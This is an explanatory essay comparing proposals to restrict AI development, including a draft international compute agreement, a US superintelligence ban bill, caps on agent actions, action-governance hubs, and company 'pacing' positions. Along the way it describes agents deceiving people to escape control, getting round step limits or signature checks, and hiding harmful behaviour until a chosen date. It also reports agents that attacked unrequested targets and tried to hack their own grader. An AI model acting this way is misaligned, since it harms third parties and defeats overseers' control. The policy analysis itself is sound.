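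An oracle's answers could do great harm in the wrong hands. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the large-scale risks of advanced AI to increasingly capable tools. Their examples include new biological weapons, large cyberattacks and mass surveillance. In each case, an oracle could supply the knowledge and people could act on it. But they think humanity would probably survive such disasters. The danger of misuse alone is therefore a better argument for restricting who can use an oracle than for banning its training.

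The oracle could also help people build the forbidden agent. A developer could ask it for a training method that needs less computing power, then write and run the program himself. Any legal limit on the resources for building agents would become less effective as the permitted oracles improved. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research, partly because better algorithms could make up for restrictions on hardware. An oracle would also speed up research, though less than a large number of agents would, since people would still have to run the experiments.

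Someone could also turn the oracle itself into an agent. If that takes only a scaffold, a ban limited to agents would still let people obtain everything they need to build one.

Finally, an exemption for tools gives every developer a reason to call its product a tool. A company could claim, perhaps sincerely, to be making a general assistant for scientists that was good at thinking and bad at acting. A regulator would struggle to prove otherwise because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training.

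Supporters of Scientist AI could answer some of this by pointing to the second copy that would check its answers. People can fairly easily write inputs that get around the restrictions on ordinary chatbots, which is discouraging, although nobody designed those chatbots the way Bengio and colleagues recommend. A thief who copied the weights could also run them without the second copy.

### The draft agreement between states

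Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their draft agreement is meant to postpone artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think the postponement might have to last decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The authors think neither country could achieve much alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that refused.

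The central rule concerns the total number of operations in a training run:

- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and has to accept monitoring.
- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, a developer needs neither.

Training the model from the earlier example, with a hundred billion weights and ten trillion tokens, would take six times the compute allowed by the upper limit. Training a model with 1.7 billion weights on a trillion tokens would just reach the lower limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Both are openly available models from 2025, and the agreement would forbid anyone to train another with as much compute.

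The proposal sets a low limit of $10^{24}$ on the grounds that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. The parties could change the thresholds during negotiations or afterwards.

These thresholds don't depend on whether a system is an agent, even though the authors fear agents most. They think the gravest and least reversible risk comes from systems that stop being passive tools and become able to disempower humanity permanently. They agree with Cohen and colleagues about this threat, but they also believe that developers can't choose a model's goals and that inspectors can't read those goals from its weights. If they are right, agency is a poor basis for a rule, because a regulator can't rely on anyone's assurance that a large model is only an oracle but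 can at least count the operations in advance.

This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that operations are easier to measure than agency, not that every large oracle is dangerous. The agreement treats them all as dangerous because its authors see no reliable way to identify the ones that aren't.

To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate and monitor AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a plausible rate, together they perform about $5.5 \times 10^{20}$ a day. They would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach $10^{22}$. A small group with unmonitored chips could therefore quite easily train a model in the middle band without permission, but would have great difficulty secretly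 exceeding the upper limit.

### Why the agreement also restricts research

That arithmetic assumes that a given number of operations always buys the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed to reach a given level has fallen by a factor of three each year. If $C_0$ operations are needed now, then after $t$ years a developer would need

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}.$$

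At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A model as capable as one trained today at the upper limit would then need only $10^{22}$ FLOP, and developers could train it with almost no oversight. After ten years it would need about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which a single chip from the example above would complete in twelve hours. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. If it does, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The authors doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

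Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, is estimated to have cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a discovery that makes much better use of post-training, or of computing power while a model is running, because there might be little warning. Somebody might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far less computing power.

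The agreement would therefore restrict research that helps make general models more capable or violations harder to detect. For training runs in the middle band, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. The authors believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they aren't excited about proposing it.

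This part of the agreement affects whether to exempt oracles, because developers of oracles and agents use the same pretraining. A more efficient way to pretrain an oracle is also a more efficient way to begin making an agent. If oracles were exempt, companies could keep publishing and selling such improvements, and the computing limit on agents would have to keep falling to compensate. A legislator who wants to exempt oracles has to either accept this or restrict the research anyway, which would make the exemption less valuable to the companies that make oracles.

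Scher and colleagues judge that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it at once, but they say the political will doesn't exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures for transparency and mutual confidence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this assessment in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

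The case for banning training by scale or capability depends on nobody having yet trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could automate much of AI development. Once such a system exists, according to the draft, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which would be more invasive. The condition is becoming harder to meet as AI agents improve. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete nearly half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which doesn't make them such a system but brings them closer than anything available when the draft was written.

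### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The draft agreement is a proposal by researchers, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put a related idea before the US Congress. Sanders's office announced the forthcoming bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Neither bill had left committee by early November.

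The sponsors want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. The ban would cover systems based on what they can do, and the pause would cover them based on how much computing power went into them.

Their published definitions of superintelligence differ in ways that matter for oracles. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office written before they introduced the bill, covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" cognitive capabilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. It separately covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their 23 September press release, which Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance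 across most domains, and it has no clause about modification. A system that equals human experts in many fields but surpasses them in few would meet the first definition but not the second.

Neither version requires a system to act on its own to count as superintelligent. An oracle that reasons better than people across most fields already meets the banned level of cognitive performance, whether or not anybody connects it to a scaffold. The clause about easy modification would matter more for a model that doesn't yet meet the definition but could with a little more work, such as a pretrained model that needs only a short period of post-training. Courts would have to decide what "easily" means. The second half of the definition serves the sponsors' aim less well, because an oracle might be able to plan a seizure of power but couldn't execute one.

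The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. An oracle could help design weapons or deceive humans just by answering questions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human input.

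This part of the bill might affect existing products. The sponsors say that recent models have hacked into computers, created new viruses and automated research to build smarter AI. Researchers have also found current models deceiving people in experiments. The ban could cover much more than the hypothetical machine in the bill's title, depending on how capable a system must be in these areas to qualify.

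The pause would cover systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI agreement, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already on the market. The Standard's account implies that a developer couldn't escape the pause by training an existing model only slightly further. Once the pause ended, developers would have to submit plans in advance and obtain final approval before public release.

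The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

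The three proposals would treat the same systems quite differently:

| System | Cohen and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Sanders and Casar, during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-failure predictor, $10^{20}$ FLOP | legal | legal without approval | not paused |
| Long-term planning agent, $10^{23}$ FLOP | illegal if above the capability limit | needs approval and monitoring | not paused |
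| General oracle, $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | legal | illegal | not paused |
| General oracle, $10^{26}$ FLOP | legal | illegal | paused |

The last column leaves out the bill's bans on superintelligence and its precursors, which would apply to a system of any size. These bans could catch a dangerous model that a threshold would miss because it used little computing power. But a regulator can establish what a model can do only after somebody has trained it, so the sponsors need the pause, or some other control on training, to prevent such a system from being built.

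The bill's prospects have improved since September but are still not good. When the sponsors released it, Republicans controlled Congress, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said that it faced long odds. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, then urged her party to make the pause and the ban a priority from the first day. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027 because bills expire at the end of a Congress. President Trump has said he will only encourage superintelligence, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by the count in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, which is well short of two thirds even if all of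 them supported the bill.

### A test that combines autonomy with other properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes something between these positions in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would limit systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would permit tools, and would also cap computing power.

Requiring autonomy, generality and intelligence together makes the test narrower than a rule based on any one of them. A self-driving car has a lot of autonomy but can do only one kind of job. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may outperform every human at that task, but it has neither autonomy nor generality. The question-answerer for scientists is the difficult case. It lacks only autonomy, so on the combined test alone it would count as a tool. But adding a scaffold might give it autonomy, and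 whoever added the scaffold might not be the developer who trained the model.

The caps on computing power limit how capable a tool can be, and therefore how capable an agent somebody could make from it. Systems above the cap are forbidden whether or not they are agents, so agency only determines which systems below it are restricted. Somebody who believes that oracles are safe but isn't certain could reasonably prefer this arrangement, because a mistake about one oracle would have limited consequences. But it keeps a problem from each of the approaches it combines. Regulators would have to judge autonomy, which MIRI's thresholds don't require, and the cap would still forbid some harmless large oracles.

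### Whether these rules forbid too much

The main criticism of banning by scale or capability is that it would stop much harmless and useful work. Under the MIRI agreement, a university couldn't train a general question-answerer with $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP even if the system never left a sealed laboratory. Some people who share the fears behind the American bill have similar doubts about it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, with taking superintelligence seriously, but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

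The upper limit would rule out the very large training runs that Scientist AI may need. A smaller version could fall in the monitored band, where developers may use only approved methods. Scientist AI is a new method, so the coalition would have to approve it specially. The agreement could therefore block the research most likely to show that a capable oracle can be safe.

Proponents reply first that much would stay legal. Under the MIRI agreement, people could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could train small models freely. The restrictions on research would exempt safe systems with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. Casar likewise says that his bill wouldn't pause all AI, and speaks enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. These exceptions preserve most of what AI already does and many narrow uses, but they do much less for a scientist who wants a better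 general model than the ones that exist.

The second reply is about the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that societies already take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

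They also respond to the suggestion that a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the safety research itself. They say early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones might be neither trustworthy nor controllable. The first point applies equally to oracles and agents. The second is weaker for oracles, because a system with no goals of its own would have no reason to sabotage the research. It is as strong for oracles only if one doubts that developers could build such a system, or could tell that they had.

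The argument from a 10% risk supports doing something drastic, but it doesn't by itself support including oracles. For that, the relevant quantity is how much risk would remain under a ban on agents alone. Let $r_A$ be the probability of catastrophe under that narrower ban, $r_B$ the probability under a ban that also covers oracles, $L$ the loss in a catastrophe and $V$ the value of the oracles that people would have to give up. Covering oracles is worthwhile if

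$$(r_A - r_B)\,L > V.$$

Suppose the risk without any ban is 10%. If oracles are hard to convert into agents and a ban on agents cuts the risk to 2%, extending the ban to oracles could remove at most another two percentage points. If oracles are easy to convert and the narrower ban leaves the risk at 9%, extending it could remove up to nine. Proponents can fairly answer that even one percentage point of extinction risk is a great deal, since it corresponds to 80 million expected deaths with eight billion people alive. But $V$ could be large too, especially if a trustworthy oracle would help people learn to build safe agents, because forbidding it would then also raise $r_B$.

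## The case against a training ban

Someone who shares the fears behind a training ban can still think it is the wrong law. Governments could instead regulate what agents do once they exist. A ban would also deny people products they value highly, and it would bind only the countries and companies that accept it.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, would regulate agents by how many steps they may take without a human. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), he calls Cohen and colleagues' case against developing long-term planning agents compelling, but he objects to using the size of a training run as the main measure of how dangerous an agent is.

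The trouble is that much of the reasoning ability of current agents comes from computation at the time of use. A developer can let a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or have it explore a tree of possible steps and extend the promising ones. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If the attempts are independent and something can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

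$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty independent attempts. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again. But the extra attempts don't add to the number of operations in the training run, so a limit on training would miss whatever they contribute.

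Osogami doesn't think a limit on computation at the time of use would work either. Researchers know less about how ability grows with this kind of computation, and some models are designed to need very little of it. One use is also hard to separate from the next, since an agent can store its results and another agent can pick them up later. Many people can run the same agent at once without knowing about one another. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a harmful shortcut, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent runs will find it, even if every run stays within the limit.

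He would therefore count actions. Developers would give each agent a list of permitted actions, all of them safe when taken alone in normal circumstances. Searching the web could be on the list and launching a nuclear weapon could not. The remaining danger would come from long combinations of harmless steps, and the simplest version of his rule extends the permitted length gradually:

1. Experience shows that all sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry a very low risk of catastrophe.
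2. The regulator infers that sequences of $T$ actions carry a low risk, and permits them.
3. When experience shows that the risk at length $T$ is also very low, the regulator permits $T+1$.

An agent that reaches its limit has to stop or consult a human. With a limit of five actions, the agent repairing the web server could list the files, delete the old logs, restart the server, load the page and inspect the security certificate. It would then have to consult the technician before renewing the certificate. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, so the thousands of tokens a model produces while reasoning wouldn't count toward the limit.

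Counting an agent's actions is attractive because it requires little of the regulator. Earlier work on safe agents usually focuses on whether an action is dangerous in the current state of the world, but nobody can observe that whole state or list every circumstance that might lead to human extinction. Actions are much easier to record. Developers would submit the list of actions, the limit and the safety evidence from shorter sequences, and the regulator would decide whether to allow deployment.

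That evidence would have to be enormous, though. If $N$ independent runs pass without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of one per run is below about $3/N$. After a million clean runs, the risk could still be as high as three in a million per run, which is too high if companies start a million runs every hour. Osogami also mentions that an agent might behave well until a date it has chosen in advance, which no amount of earlier experience would reveal.

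The count also depends on what a developer calls one action. An agent could write a program containing ten thousand commands and run it as a single step. Osogami says an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to establish that each is safe. Permission to run any command on a server looks like a clear example, so a strict reading of his rule would bar many of today's coding agents from deployment. For agents that work together, he would count the actions of the whole group, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident.

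### Requiring evidence before consequential actions

A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid registration. Nobody supervises her reasoning. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes the same arrangement for AI agents, which could plan however they liked but couldn't carry out certain high-risk actions themselves. Each such action would go through a piece of software called a governance hub:

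1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. The hub issues a random identifier for that request and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent contacts independent services. Each one checks a single fact and signs its answer with a secret key, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub verifies the signatures and applies fixed rules to the facts. It refuses unless the rules say otherwise.
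4. If the rules allow the action, the hub either performs it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and adds the decision to a log that exposes later tampering.

In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent has finished a new feature and needs signed evidence before deploying it. The evidence must show that the software passed its tests, that the tests covered at least 80% of the code, that at least two reviewers approved it, and that a security scan found no serious vulnerabilities. The agent can't forge this evidence because it doesn't hold the signing keys, and it can't reuse an earlier approval because the identifier wouldn't match.

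The arrangement catches errors that software watching the agent can't detect. The command to deploy looks the same whether or not the tests passed, and only an outside record shows whether they did. The arrangement also avoids a problem facing every proposal to ban agents, because the hub doesn't have to determine whether a request comes from an agent, an oracle with a scaffold or a person.

Salfeld-Nebgen's proof of concept illustrates the mechanism but provides no evidence about how it would perform in a hospital or a large company. An organisation would have to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and the hub would ignore the rest. Collecting several signatures takes time, so the method suits rare and serious actions better than routine ones. Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that an agent could divide a harmful goal into steps that each satisfy the rules, much as a doctor can complete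 all the paperwork for a prescription with an improper purpose.

### Whether such rules would bind a capable system

Supporters of a ban reply that rules on use don't constrain a system that can ignore them. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent would have an incentive to deceive people and remove them from control. It would then also have an incentive to get around a limit on autonomous steps or a requirement for signatures.

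The reply is most damaging to Osogami's suggestions for enforcement. He proposes that the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at the limit, perhaps because the developer had built the limit into its objective. This assumes that the developer can give the agent the intended objective, which supporters of a ban doubt. A developer could instead put the counter in the scaffold, where the model's output couldn't directly change it. Osogami accepts that malicious people could evade his rule, and would rely on penalties for developers and deployers who break the law.

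The governance hub does better because it withholds the ability to act instead of relying on the agent to obey. To deploy software without the password to a production server, an agent would have to steal a key, compromise one of the services that sign the evidence, or find a route that nobody had thought to govern. Most current agents would probably fail, but an agent much better than people at breaking into computers might succeed.

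A hub protects only the routes that a developer intends its agents to use, and agents have already gone outside the routes their developer intended. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack into the software that was grading them. The economic damage was small, and people regained control.

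A training ban has to restrain only people, whereas a rule on an agent's use has to withstand both the people who want to break it and, if Cohen is right, the agent. The ban loses this advantage for agents that already exist and for any that a developer trains illegally. Cohen and colleagues' ban would still allow weaker agents, which the hub or a limit on steps could govern. Osogami himself regards training size as one part of a broader system of regulation. The argument for governing actions is therefore a good reason to add rules, but those rules could replace a ban only if agents remain too weak to get around them.

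### What people gain by letting systems act

A ban on capable agents would also sacrifice some of the benefits of advanced AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will be more useful and more intelligent than what he calls tool AIs, which only calculate and advise. Tool AIs include oracles. He is responding to the suggestion that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from tools alone.

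The argument about usefulness begins with the human who has to act on a tool's advice. If that person's work takes up a fraction $h$ of the total time, then even an infinitely fast tool can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{h}.$$

This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Suppose the repair of the web server takes an hour, and the technician spends half of it reading answers and typing commands. However good the oracle is, the repair will still take at least thirty minutes, but an agent can do it in less. As AI gets faster, the human takes up a larger share of the total time, so there is more to gain from removing her.

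Human involvement can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Finding enough supervisors can also be hard when operations grow quickly. Branwen reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs that some pilots were starting to approve decisions without scrutiny.

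Branwen's examples are mostly from before 2020, but recent behaviour at AI companies is consistent with them. Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day in October, or $600,000 over 250 working days. These figures use list prices, which exceed OpenAI's own costs, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting its product as indispensable. Even so, this much use suggests that people who know agents unusually well find them worth a lot of scarce computing power.

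Earnings are a weaker test, because companies sell agents and chatbots together. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters and claims a potential market of $30 trillion. The profits are for the whole company, and the market figure is an estimate of what customters might one day spend, which Anthropic was preparing to present to investors before selling shares to the public. Neither number measures how much revenue Anthropic would lose if it could sell only an oracle.

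Unreliability also limits the gain for now. Naam estimated from OpenAI's data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. If so, somebody has to check their longer work, which brings back part of the human delay. The commercial value of agents therefore depends partly on the expectation that they will need less checking.

Supporters of a ban agree that agents are attractive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, says AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. Critics take this as evidence of how much a ban would sacrifice, while supporters take it as the reason companies won't hold back voluntarily. Branwen's economic argument fits the supporters' conclusion fairly well, because it explains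 why an agreement to stick to tools would be unstable. He acknowledges that regulation could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Branwen's second claim matters more to anyone who hopes an oracle could match an agent's intelligence. His short proof is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better whenever some other action helps. As he acknowledges, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful.

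Part of the argument against a ban is that a system can learn from far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a chemical reaction begins, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it receives results from randomly chosen temperatures, it needs about a thousand of them. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, which takes only ten experiments. In simple problems like this one, the number of examples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ for a passive learner and to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a learner that chooses.

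Passive data also has gaps. Human experts avoid the most foolish mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of what happens after one. A model trained only on those records may behave strangely as soon as it meets a situation they don't cover. Branwen's best-known example is AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's leading Go players. It first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then surpassed all human players by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

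Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose during 2025, and Bengio and colleagues don't attribute the rise mainly to bigger training runs. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a plausible cause, but the models also began to use more computation for each answer. The scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from RL and how much from the extra computation.

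This evidence also does not establish Branwen's conclusion. The exam tests only whether a model can answer questions, which an oracle can do too. A system could make many of the choices on Branwen's list inside a computer, without any plan for the outside world. These include which part of an image to examine, how long to continue a calculation and which examples to study next. Cohen and colleagues' ban would therefore leave most of these techniques legal.

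The evidence therefore favours learning by trial and error over learning only from fixed data, but it doesn't show that a system has to run servers or trade shares to become highly intelligent. A ban on all RL would probably make systems a good deal less intelligent. A ban on RL for long real-world tasks might reduce their intelligence much less, but how much less is uncertain. AlphaGo played against itself in a simulation with perfectly known rules, and nobody has a comparable simulation of a business or a biological cell.

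### What prediction alone could provide

Supporters of a ban can accept that agents are better for some purposes but reply that prediction alone may be enough for science and medicine. They can cite one of Branwen's own examples, in which a developer trains a model on chemical structures, labeled by whether they turned out to be useful drugs, and asks it to classify new ones. Doctors would then run the trials and decide what to give their patients.

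By Amdahl's law, replacing a tool with an agent saves little time when human decisions are a small part of the work. Suppose it takes ten years to develop a drug, and people spend two months of that time reading the model's predictions and deciding what to do. An agent that decided instantly would shorten the work from 120 months to 118, a gain of less than 2%. Laboratory work and trials take up most of the rest, and an agent wouldn't make the body respond faster to treatment. High-frequency trading, by contrast, would be impossible if a person had to make each decision, because computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second.

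An agent's advantage from choosing its own data also shrinks when each experiment takes weeks. A tool can recommend the most informative next experiment, and a scientist can carry it out. She gets nearly all the benefit of the ten-step search described above without giving the system control of her laboratory. An agent would have a larger advantage in a laboratory where robots perform thousands of short experiments a day.

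Eric Drexler's 2019 report "Reframing Superintelligence", which Branwen lists, disagrees with him about the economics. According to Branwen, Drexler argues that tools for narrow domains will win commercially despite the benefits of agency. Developments in software since then support Branwen's view, but medicine may still turn out closer to Drexler's forecast.

Software remains the hardest case for this reply, because the work happens at computer speed, mistakes are often reversible, and companies already depend on agents. Someone who defends a ban by pointing to medicine still has to show that the risk is large enough to justify the loss in software.

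### Governments that would have to agree

Even a worthwhile ban might fail if others ignored it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *llms as a planning overhang*, applies this objection to bans that cover only agents. It suggests that people will build agents anyway, because machine learning researchers love making things. Meanwhile, permitted language models would get better at planning, and any agent eventually built could use them. The essay raises the possibility of speeding up work on agents so that they arrive while the available planners are still weak. That advice follows only if a ban is certain to fail, because if a ban might hold for decades, hurrying would needlessly give up that delay.

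The US administration has been hostile to a slowdown. In September, two days after several heads of AI companies called for one, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees leadership in AI as a central part of the competition with China and wants minimal regulation. Trump insisted that he wasn't downplaying the risk (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*).

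The administration has since accepted some safety measures. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits what anyone may train. Congress could go further, and the Democratic victories in November have made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, but Trump could veto one.

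Chinese reactions to the American proposals have been distrustful. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, describing the call for a slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. The newspaper's position is a clue to the government's view, but it isn't a formal statement of policy.

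The newspaper was also responding to a proposal that favored the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and better protecting models from theft. China's hostility to that plan doesn't show how it would respond to an agreement that limited both countries equally.

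### Companies that want a slower pace

The leading American companies have moved closer to supporters of a ban during 2026, but they still reject one. In September Amodei wrote that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models, citing the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would confirm that they had. He made it clear that this "pacing" doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

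Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He argues that researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a ban enacted too early would prevent the research that makes powerful AI safer. Cohen would reply that lessons from weaker agents may not apply to the first agent able to recognise a test. A ban enacted now would also leave existing models available for study.

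Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He then outlines a law with five elements:

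- assessments of risk
- testing and auditing
- evaluators based inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
- control over the pace of progress at the frontier.

The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It also reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model.

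In practice, Amodei's law might sometimes resemble a ban. The government could halt development of a model too powerful to contain, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making more capable models. Amodei and Cohen disagree about whether a developer can currently produce adequate evidence of safety. Amodei would let a company proceed once it had passed the required assessments. Cohen believes no test can yet show that a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent is safe, so he would not let developers train one.

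OpenAI published its own position on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want evolving limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

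The company suggests setting the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight possible tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Pretraining minimises the same sum, so the measure applies to oracles as well as agents. OpenAI's idea is therefore closer to Scher and colleagues' limit on all large models than to Cohen and colleagues' ban on agents. But later training on long tasks could make a model a much better agent without lowering its perplexity, which is presumably one reason OpenAI would combine the measure with other evaluations.

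The other companies have said less about legal limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for pacing, according to Alberto, yet Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would restrict deployment but not training.

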